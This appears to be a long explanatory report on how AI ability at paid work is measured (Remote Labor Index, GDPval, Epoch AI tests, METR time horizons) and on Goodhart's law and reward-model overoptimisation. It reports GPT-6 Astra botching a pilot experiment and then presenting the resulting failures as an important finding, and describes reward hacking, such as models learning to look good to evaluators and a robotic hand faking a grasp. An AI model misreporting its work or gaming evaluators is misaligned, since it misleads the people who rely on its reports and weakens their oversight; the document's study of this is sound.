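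Test makers tend to leave out tasks that involve other people, because they are hard to standardise. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started with more than 6,000 O*NET-based tasks that a language model can attempt in text, and experienced workers supplied over 60,000 evaluations. The sample of text-based work is unusually broad, but each task starts after someone has decided what text to produce.

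### Experts' tasks and blind comparison

GDPval, which OpenAI published in autumn 2025, follows the economic definition closely. From the sectors that contribute most to America's GDP, OpenAI chose 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each one, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the model's version with the professional's, without knowing which was which.

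In the first results, the best model's work was at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues accept that this is close to human parity, but only on certain kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration.

Blind comparison guards against prejudice for or against AI, although experts may sometimes recognise a model's style. A tie or a win shows that a model's work compares well with one professional's work on one occasion, but not that a client could use it. If the professional had a bad day, both versions might need more work. A model could also win most comparisons with tidy, thorough documents but occasionally make a mistake that would get an employee fired, and the win rate would count that mistake as a single loss.

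### Freelance projects and a client's standard

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), which Mazeika and colleagues released in October 2025, uses whole projects and a stricter pass mark. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. After checking 550 projects and adding some from elsewhere, they kept 240, in fields including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished product. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

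They organised the projects by Upwork's categories because O*NET's suited long-term occupations better than freelance work. Their final list covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, work whose results take time to appear, and work that is hard to evaluate in a web browser, such as programming the back end of a website. They point out that even a perfect score would leave much remote work untested.

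Three people judge each AI submission alongside the professional's version, and the majority decides. A submission passes if it is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every submission failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two judges who each accepted 3% of submissions at random would agree 0.97² + 0.03² = 94% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI work gets more complex.

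The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, earned a pass on 2.5% of the projects. These were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value. Across all the systems, the most common problem was poor quality, which affected 45.6% of submissions. 35.7% were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes, and 17.6% had corrupted files.

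Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, Import AI (2026) reported that the best score had reached 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), this was Claude Fable 5's result on 218 of the 240 projects, because American export controls had interrupted the test. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the missing projects. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the test with Scale AI, gives 15.8% in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which is what 38 successes in 240 projects would produce. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

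Part of the rise from the previous best score of 4.2% may come from a better harness. It gave each model a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI agent, which the earlier systems lacked, to criticise the work as a demanding client would. The first agent revised the work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out.

The score more than doubled again by November. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the latest figures from the launch of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026): 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The test has 240 projects, so the gap between the last two is about one project. The margin of error on Fable 5.2's score is about 6 points, so its lead over the other two is very unlikely to be due to chance. Hinchcliffe rightly warns against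 reading 41.3% as the share of jobs that AI can do.

### Why people still do the judging

Paying three people to examine every project is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions in the relevant programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier systems, the same share as the human judges, and then tried it on newer models.

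| | Human judges | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer compare versions. But it had learned its threshold for acceptable work from weak submissions, and it passed better-looking work that was not acceptable. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while the 3D model was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents are bad at operating professional software. Tests that depend on AI judges can therefore become inaccurate just as models become good enough for the absolute score to matter.

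### An employer's own tasks

Epoch AI tested models on work that its employees do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the test used six models and 11 tasks. Epoch AI scored the work against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task to a model.

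Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, with 65% each. The researchers would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

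The newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short. Part of the reason no model succeeded is how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If an employer keeps removing tasks from its test once models can do them, models will keep failing the rest, however much of the original job they have taken over.

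Epoch AI's tasks are also few and come from a single small organisation, but the judges know exactly what the work is for. APEX-Agents, which the company Mercor released in January 2026, draws on larger professions. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, and the AI has to find what it needs among the files and programs of a simulated office. The best agent at launch completed 24% of the tasks on its first attempt.

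Most of these test makers have a commercial interest in the scores. OpenAI sells some of the models that GDPval tests, so it benefits from high scores. Mercor and Scale AI sell developers training data and evaluations made by human experts, so low scores help advertise their services. Epoch AI's staff had a personal stake, because they were judging whether software could replace them. These interests are a reason to prefer tests that outsiders can inspect, though they don't show that the results are wrong. The RLI keeps 230 of its projects private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders can check only the other ten.

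### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which describes a model's capability by the length of task it can handle. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the answers. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

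log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person time t. The model's ability is α, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At the horizon h the chance is 50%, so the left side is zero and log₂ h = α/β. The formula then simplifies to:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β log₂(h / t)

Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and β is 0.7. A 4-hour task is half as long as the horizon, so the right side is 0.7 and the model's chance of success is 67%. For a 2-hour task it is 80%, and for a 16-hour task 33%. This model's 80% horizon is only 2 hours, which is a more useful figure than the 8-hour horizon for anyone who needs reliable work.

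The 50% horizon is measured in the time people take to do tasks, though it is often misread as the time a model can work on its own. Models usually take much less time than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a 2-hour horizon may also succeed consistently at some 2-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals METR times are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might finish a "2-hour" task much sooner.

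| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first three estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the last from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The intervals widened because METR was running out of difficult tasks. In May 2026, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

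METR's most recent measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, growing a little more than threefold a year.

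### How firm the estimates are

The horizon depends on the list of tasks. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. The doubling time calculated for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in that suite lasting 8 hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid human times for 29% of all the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

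*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Accounting for these failures lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's professionals were consistently faster or slower than typical ones, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be anything from 17 to 92.

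The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all the horizons twice as long does not change how fast they double. The trend would be wrong only if the error varied with task length, for example because METR had hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check whether this had happened.

### Whether longer tasks are harder

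Hours are easier to understand than points on an index, but a horizon is only useful if longer tasks are harder for AI. In METR's own suite they generally are, but difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found this by estimating the relationship between length and difficulty from 228 tasks and 26 models, without fixing its shape in advance. A model whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons measured in hours have grown exponentially.

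Length also works reasonably well for some mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to a well-known collection of problems that people solve by programming. A different curve gives similar horizons and much the same ranking of the models. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed properties of the models. METR also finds that horizons grow exponentially in several other fields, but their lengths differ greatly, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

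The time a freelance project takes a person is, by itself, a poor guide to whether an AI can do it. The Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken the professionals, and models did no worse on the long ones. Models failed at some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or testing a game by playing it, but took only minutes to do coding or digital art that takes a person hours. Longer projects could still be harder within each kind of work, and differences between kinds could be hiding the effect.

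Mertens and colleagues studied whether AI improves at office tasks in "crashing waves", where it suddenly becomes able to do a narrow set of tasks, or in "rising tides", where it improves gradually at a wide range of them. They found mostly rising tides. If this pattern continues, workers in those jobs are more likely to see AI get steadily better at many of their tasks than to see it suddenly take over one task after another.

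### Code that passes and code that people accept

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, which is unusual in paid work. METR has tested how much this matters by having people judge the same work. In August 2025, it ran a study with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of its code was ready to use. The usual problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code. In a later, larger study of SWE-bench Verified, maintainers would have rejected about half of the edits that passed the automated tests.

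Newer models may write code that maintainers like better, but METR's November update suggests that some gap remains for work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the staff rated the design work of recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

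OpenAI similarly found that its models did worse on real tasks its own employees gave them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Training may partly explain this, because developers can automatically reward a model for correct code or mathematics but not for a good choice of research project.

### One model, several scores

GPT-6 Astra has taken several of these tests, so its results show how much the score depends on the test.

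| Test | Source of tasks | Judge | What the score counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' past projects | Three people | Whole projects that a client would accept | 20.8% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI's own work | Epoch AI, with a rubric | Requirements met | 65% |
| METR's time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Mostly automated checks | Length of task with 50% success | About a working week |

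Much of the gap between 20.8% and 65% comes from differences in scoring. The RLI gives no credit for a project that is nearly good enough, while Epoch AI gives credit for each requirement met. If a model had a 65% chance of meeting each of a task's ten requirements, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰). Astra would score zero on Epoch AI's tasks under the RLI's scoring method, and its RLI score would almost certainly be well above 20.8% if projects were scored by requirement.

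The same arithmetic can make progress look slow and then sudden. Raising the success rate on each requirement from 65% to 90% would raise the share of fully acceptable projects from 1.3% to 35%. Real requirements are not independent, so the jump would be less sharp, but a score for whole projects can still rise quickly after years near zero. Developers can therefore track progress better with the success rate on individual requirements, though the share of projects that pass is more useful to a client who wants to hand over a whole project.

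Scores also depend on the kind of work. The RLI includes a lot of design, video and 3D modelling, where a model has to look at its own work to notice mistakes, whereas a model that writes software can run the program and fix what fails. Scores are higher still on tests of narrower skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks such as filling in forms and updating records on a computer. Those skills are useful in many jobs, but operating a computer is only a small part of office work.

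### Saving labour without finishing the job

Employers don't need an AI that finishes every task. If a model attempts a project first and a person redoes it whenever the result is unacceptable, the expected human time is:

c + (1 − p)T

Here T is the time the project takes a person, p is the model's chance of success and c is the time needed to check its work. Using the model saves time on average whenever p is greater than c/T. With Astra's success rate of 20.8% and the RLI's median project of 11.5 hours, the model would save an average of 2.4 hours per project before subtracting the time spent checking. If checking takes an hour, the net saving is about 12% of the work. An unacceptable attempt may also contain parts worth keeping, which would save more time.

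Checking could easily take longer than an hour, though. The RLI's judges needed only 11.4 minutes on average, but they could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version. A client has no such version, and some mistakes are hard to see. Anyone who trusted Astra's account of its pilot experiment would have believed a false conclusion about the models it tested, which could cost far more than doing the experiment by hand.

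The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. The average RLI project cost about $633, so at a 15.8% success rate each attempt would produce an average of about $100 in accepted work, if the successful projects were typical in price. A client would lose money if every attempt used the full budget. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same calculation gives about $261 per attempt.

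In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that directly measured how AI affects human working time. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and even afterwards believed AI had made them 20% faster. Workers' own estimates of the time they save are therefore weak evidence.

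A second trial, with newer tools, suggested that AI sped developers up instead. METR reported in February 2026 that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and that new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%. METR thought the true savings were probably larger. Many developers had become so used to AI that they wouldn't submit some tasks if they might have to do them without it, and AI probably helped most with those tasks.

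By November 2026 METR was studying AI's effect on a whole company. According to Newsroom America, METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic suggests that AI might be doubling the speed of the company's AI progress. Such a speedup is compatible with the failures at Epoch AI, because researchers at Anthropic can discard bad output, correct what is nearly right and decide what to try next.

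## Goodhart's law: why optimising a measure weakens it

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once people use it as a target. It began as a remark about central banks, and people now apply it to almost any number someone is trying to raise. For example, an AI developer that knows which tests its customers look at can train its models with those tests in mind and release whichever version scores highest.

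### From money to test scores

In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to measure that amount, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. The UK adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984) calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*. By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom could explain some of this, but the breakdown was worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

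At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he says he meant it as a throwaway line and based it on limited evidence. He says it tends to be true because people change their behaviour when they have an incentive to meet a target, and because the authorities who set the target also want it met, so they may overlook manipulation to claim a success. An AI company that publishes its own benchmark results is in much the same position as those authorities.

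The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say he arguably reached it first. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, companies in Texarkana gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each child's test scores rose. The companies turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was higher scores on that test, and a developer could defend training a model on a benchmark's questions in the same way. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators as long as teachers were aiming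 at general competence.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, which was only that a statistical relationship tends to collapse when it is used for control.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Let V be what people care about, such as the ability to fix bugs, and let U be the score they use as a proxy for it. People trust U because, among the models they have checked, those with higher U also had higher V. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes this statistical relationship to collapse. Someone can optimise U by selecting the highest scorers from existing models, or by changing a model to raise its score. Either way, the resulting models may not resemble the ones people checked. Manheim and Garrabrant describe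 four variants, which often occur together.

In the regressional variant, U is an imperfect measure of V, so selecting for a high U also selects for errors that happen to raise it. For example, part of the top model's lead on a leaderboard is usually due to luck.

In the extremal variant, optimisation produces cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. The same thing can happen when a benchmark's grader has learned from examples in which longer answers were better. A model that keeps lengthening its answers will keep gaining points after the extra length stops helping. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between these two variants to that between estimating a value within the range of the data and estimating one beyond it. Extremal failures are harder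 to anticipate because the change can be sharp and the earlier data may show no sign of it.

Causal effects arise when someone intervenes to change scores. Suppose scores on two school tests are correlated partly because some students are better at taking tests. A teacher who drills everyone in test-taking will raise scores on both, but the correlation between them will probably fall, because test-taking skill no longer varies much. A developer could similarly teach a model to rule out implausible options in multiple-choice questions, which would raise its score on a medical test without teaching it any medicine. This problem doesn't arise for an evaluator who only chooses among finished models.

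The adversarial variant involves someone whose aims differ from those of the person using the measure. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A company that knows buyers rely on one benchmark may train its model on that benchmark's questions. The contractors in Texarkana are another example.

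The remedy depends on which variant is at work. If the only problem is random error, an evaluator who knows the typical size of the errors can correct for them with arithmetic. Optimising less hard helps against extremal effects. Keeping the questions secret hinders an adversary but doesn't correct for luck.

### How much of a high score to believe

The arithmetic for the regressional variant is short. It starts, like classical test theory, from a score made up of true ability and an independent error:

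U = V + E

Suppose also that V and E both follow bell curves across models, and that the errors average zero. U and V vary together only because U contains V, so their covariance is var(V). The variance of U is var(V) + var(E). The line that best predicts V from U has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of U, so for a model whose score is above average:

expected advantage in V = advantage in U × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

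If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and the error has one of 5, the fraction is 100/125 = 0.8. A model that scores 20 points above average is then probably about 16 points better than average. The other 4 points or so are probably error, because fairly good models with lucky scores are much more common than excellent models with unlucky ones.

Now suppose that developers start preparing for the test, some much more than others, and that the standard deviation of the error rises to 10. The fraction falls to 100/200 = 0.5, and the same 20 points imply an advantage of only 10. The fraction falls because the preparation is uneven. If every developer's preparation added exactly 6 points, all the scores would be too high, but the gaps between models would imply the same advantages as before.

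Preparation can also raise the winning score while lowering the true ability of the model that wins. If a buyer picks the top scorer out of 100 models, its score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With the smaller error, that is about 28 points, and the model's true ability is about 22 points above average. With the larger error, the winning score is about 35 points above average, but the model's true ability is only about 18 points above.

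Even then, systems with higher scores are more capable on average. A buyer who can't get a better measure should choose the top-scoring system but expect it to be less capable than its score suggests.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition broad enough to include it covers a great deal. The example partly supports this. As long as the error stays at 5, a 20-point advantage implies 16 points of ability before and after anyone selects the top models, so only people who took the score at face value are mistaken. When preparation raises the error to 10, the relationship between score and ability changes, which is much closer to what happened to the central banks.

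### When a few errors are very large

When ability and error both follow bell curves, very large errors are so rare that a model with an extremely high score almost always has high ability too. This may not hold if errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. Suppose ability and ordinary error have standard deviations of 10 and 5, as before, but 1% of models have seen the test questions and score 40 points higher as a result.

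| Score above average | Chance that the model had seen the questions | Expected ability above average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 15.7 |
| 30 | 20% | 17.6 |
| 40 | 86% | 4.5 |

A score 40 points above average is now much weaker evidence of ability than a score 20 points above. Few models can score that high without having had the test questions in advance, so most of the models that do had them. Checking the scores of typical models would not reveal this problem, because those scores track ability well.

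Benchmark scores usually have a maximum, so their error is limited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens to measures without a maximum as selection becomes more severe. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. If V and the error are both normal, the correlation between U and V among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If V has a fixed range and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail, V rises and then levels off, after which further selection neither improves nor reduces it. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, further selection makes V worse.

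The strong form can occur when large errors follow a power law, which makes them far more common than under a bell curve. If V lies between 0 and 1 and only scores of at least m count, the average score of the candidates with ability g who clear the bar is:

m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

Here β sets how quickly large errors become rare. With m = 10 and β = 3.5, candidates with no ability (g = 0) who qualify score 16.7 on average, while those with the maximum ability (g = 1) who qualify score 16.0. The weaker candidates needed a larger error to qualify, and under a power law, errors above a higher threshold exceed it by more on average. So among the candidates who qualify, higher scores go with lower ability.

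Ability can have a heavy tail too. If exceptional ability is more common than exceptional error, the measure U becomes an excellent guide to ability among the very top scorers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the benign case.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective it is safe to be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selection should be no narrower than the top 49% of candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. This is far too cautious as general advice, because it is needlessly strict for bell curves, and in one of their own power-law examples the harm began only when selection reached about one candidate in four million. The rule does show that a high correlation isn't enough to make a measure safe to maximise.

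They also simulated a more concrete case, in which a program recommends content to a user who grows attached to whatever it has shown before. The measure of the user's satisfaction underestimated this attachment but was otherwise accurate, and its correlation with real satisfaction was 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions of the program, the best achieved a real satisfaction of 56,539, while the one that scored highest on the measure achieved 986.

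Developers often limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this doesn't solve the problem if errors in the reward have heavy tails, since some models can then earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the original. The "catastrophe" is the loss of all the improvement. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that V, the model's true usefulness, doesn't become infinitely bad when error is independent of it, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it can if the largest errors occur where V is worst. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light tails, which is reassuring, but later sources of reward could be different.

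### Experiments on learned rewards

Goodhart's law applies to training AI systems as well as testing them. To train an assistant, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They optimise the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Here U is the reward model's score, and V is how good people would find the answer.

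*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how optimising a measure can fail. An assistant writes a good answer (with a quality of 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. The bad answer scores highest because it has a feature that the reward model overrates. Even so, reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88 across the assistant's ordinary output. If the assistant writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, average quality rises at first and then falls. It is 0.74 with one answer and 0.84 with four, because four answers usually include a good one. It drops to 0.73 with 20 answers and 0.47 with 100, because a set that large nearly always includes a bad answer, which gets the highest reward.

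Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in real language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. They optimised both by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the assistant itself.

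The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a measure of how far optimisation has shifted the probabilities of the assistant's answers. For best-of-n it is approximately ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score R follows these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

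α is how much optimisation helps at first, and β is how quickly the benefit wears off. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the assistant could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the assistant for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

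Regressional error that follows a bell curve can't explain the fall in the gold score, because it would only make that score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to the extremal variant, in which the assistant's answers become unlike those the proxy learned from. They thought their models, from the GPT-3 series, were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

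Later work has confirmed the general pattern and filled in one of the gaps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, report that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in training methods that don't use a separate reward model, and that combining several reward models can reduce the damage. Their own question was how far to optimise for a given amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to answer with a clear formula. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the gain in true quality can't exceed:

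σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Optimising harder can help while K is the smaller of the two terms. Once K exceeds the other term, the data contain too little information about which answers are better, and more optimisation risks favouring answers that the proxy overrates.

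They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. As predicted, the highest gold score reached during optimisation grew roughly with √(log M). Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of people, so neither study measured what happens when the gold standard is human judgement.

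The decline can be hard to notice in deployed systems. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation rarely makes large models fail completely at a task. More often, they learn to look good to the evaluator without doing what the developer wanted.

### When optimising a measure still works

In the experiments, the gold score improved during the early stages of optimisation. This contradicts Strathern's wording, which suggests that a measure stops being a good measure as soon as someone aims at it. Developers who had refused to optimise an imperfect reward would have had worse assistants.

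How long the improvement lasts depends partly on how hard the measure is to game. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes a method that automatically improves an agent's harness. The gains were real on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks where an exact check determines whether the agent has succeeded. On WebShop, a simulated online shop with a reward that is easier to game, the method found no general rule worth adopting and left the harness unchanged. An exact check removes one source of error, but the tasks may still be a poor sample of what people want done.

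There is also good evidence that the competition for higher benchmark scores has produced more capable models. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply, and memorised answers can't account for much of the rise, because nearly all the projects are private. Models got better at paid work, although some public benchmarks may have become much poorer measures of what they were meant to test over the same period.

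The leaders' scores can bunch together even if nobody has gamed the benchmark, so saturation alone is not a sign of Goodhart's law. Suppose the leading models' abilities have a standard deviation of only 2 points, while the error's standard deviation is still 5 points. The fraction in the regression formula is then 4/29, so a 5-point lead implies a true advantage of about 0.7 points. The same benchmark could still be a very good measure across all models, including much weaker ones.

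Goodhart's law applies if a given score now indicates less ability than it used to. Neither a low correlation between score and ability among the top-scoring systems nor a high average score is enough to show this.

### Telling real gains from drift

To check whether high scores on the optimised measure, U, reflect ability, researchers can compare them with scores on an independent measure, W, that nobody has used to train or select models. Suppose W tests the same ability but has its own unrelated errors. Selecting models with a high U also selects for lucky errors in U, but doesn't affect the errors in W. The average of W among the chosen models is therefore an unbiased estimate of their average ability, even if W is fairly noisy.

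An evaluator would first record how W changed with U among models from before U became a target. If an extra 10 points on U went with an extra 8 on W, a new model that scores 20 points higher on U should score about 16 points higher on W. A gain of 15 on W would suggest that the improvement was real, while a gain of 3 would suggest that most of it was not. The evaluator needs the older models because W may simply be harder than U, in which case a lower score on W would not be evidence of drift.

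*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models trained for legal reasoning, applies the same idea during training. It tracks the difference:

gap = gain in proxy reward − a × gain in true reward

The constant a reflects how the two rewards moved together in the first tenth of training. If the proxy at first rose 2 points for every point of true reward, a is 2. If the proxy has since gained 10 points and the true reward 3, the gap is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. The method assumes that the early stage was sound, so it would miss drift that began immediately.

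The study also tracks the running correlation between the two rewards and treats a fall towards zero as a warning. That signal is more ambiguous, because the correlation may fall without any loss of quality. If training makes all of a model's answers similarly good, there will be few differences in quality for the two rewards to measure.

The hardest part is finding a W that is independent of U. If both are multiple-choice tests, a model that has learned to spot implausible options will improve on both. People's judgements have different weaknesses from an automatic grader's, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a trained model against human judgements that were not used in its training. But people can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to make it look as though it was grasping a ball. More ratings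 from the same viewpoint would not have exposed the problem, but trying to lift the ball would have.

For a benchmark, a natural choice of W is a new set of questions written to the same specification, or a sample of real work. A developer who repeatedly uses W to decide which version to release will gradually select for W's errors too. Evaluators therefore have to limit how often developers see the results or keep replacing the test.

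## Training on the test, or on tasks like it

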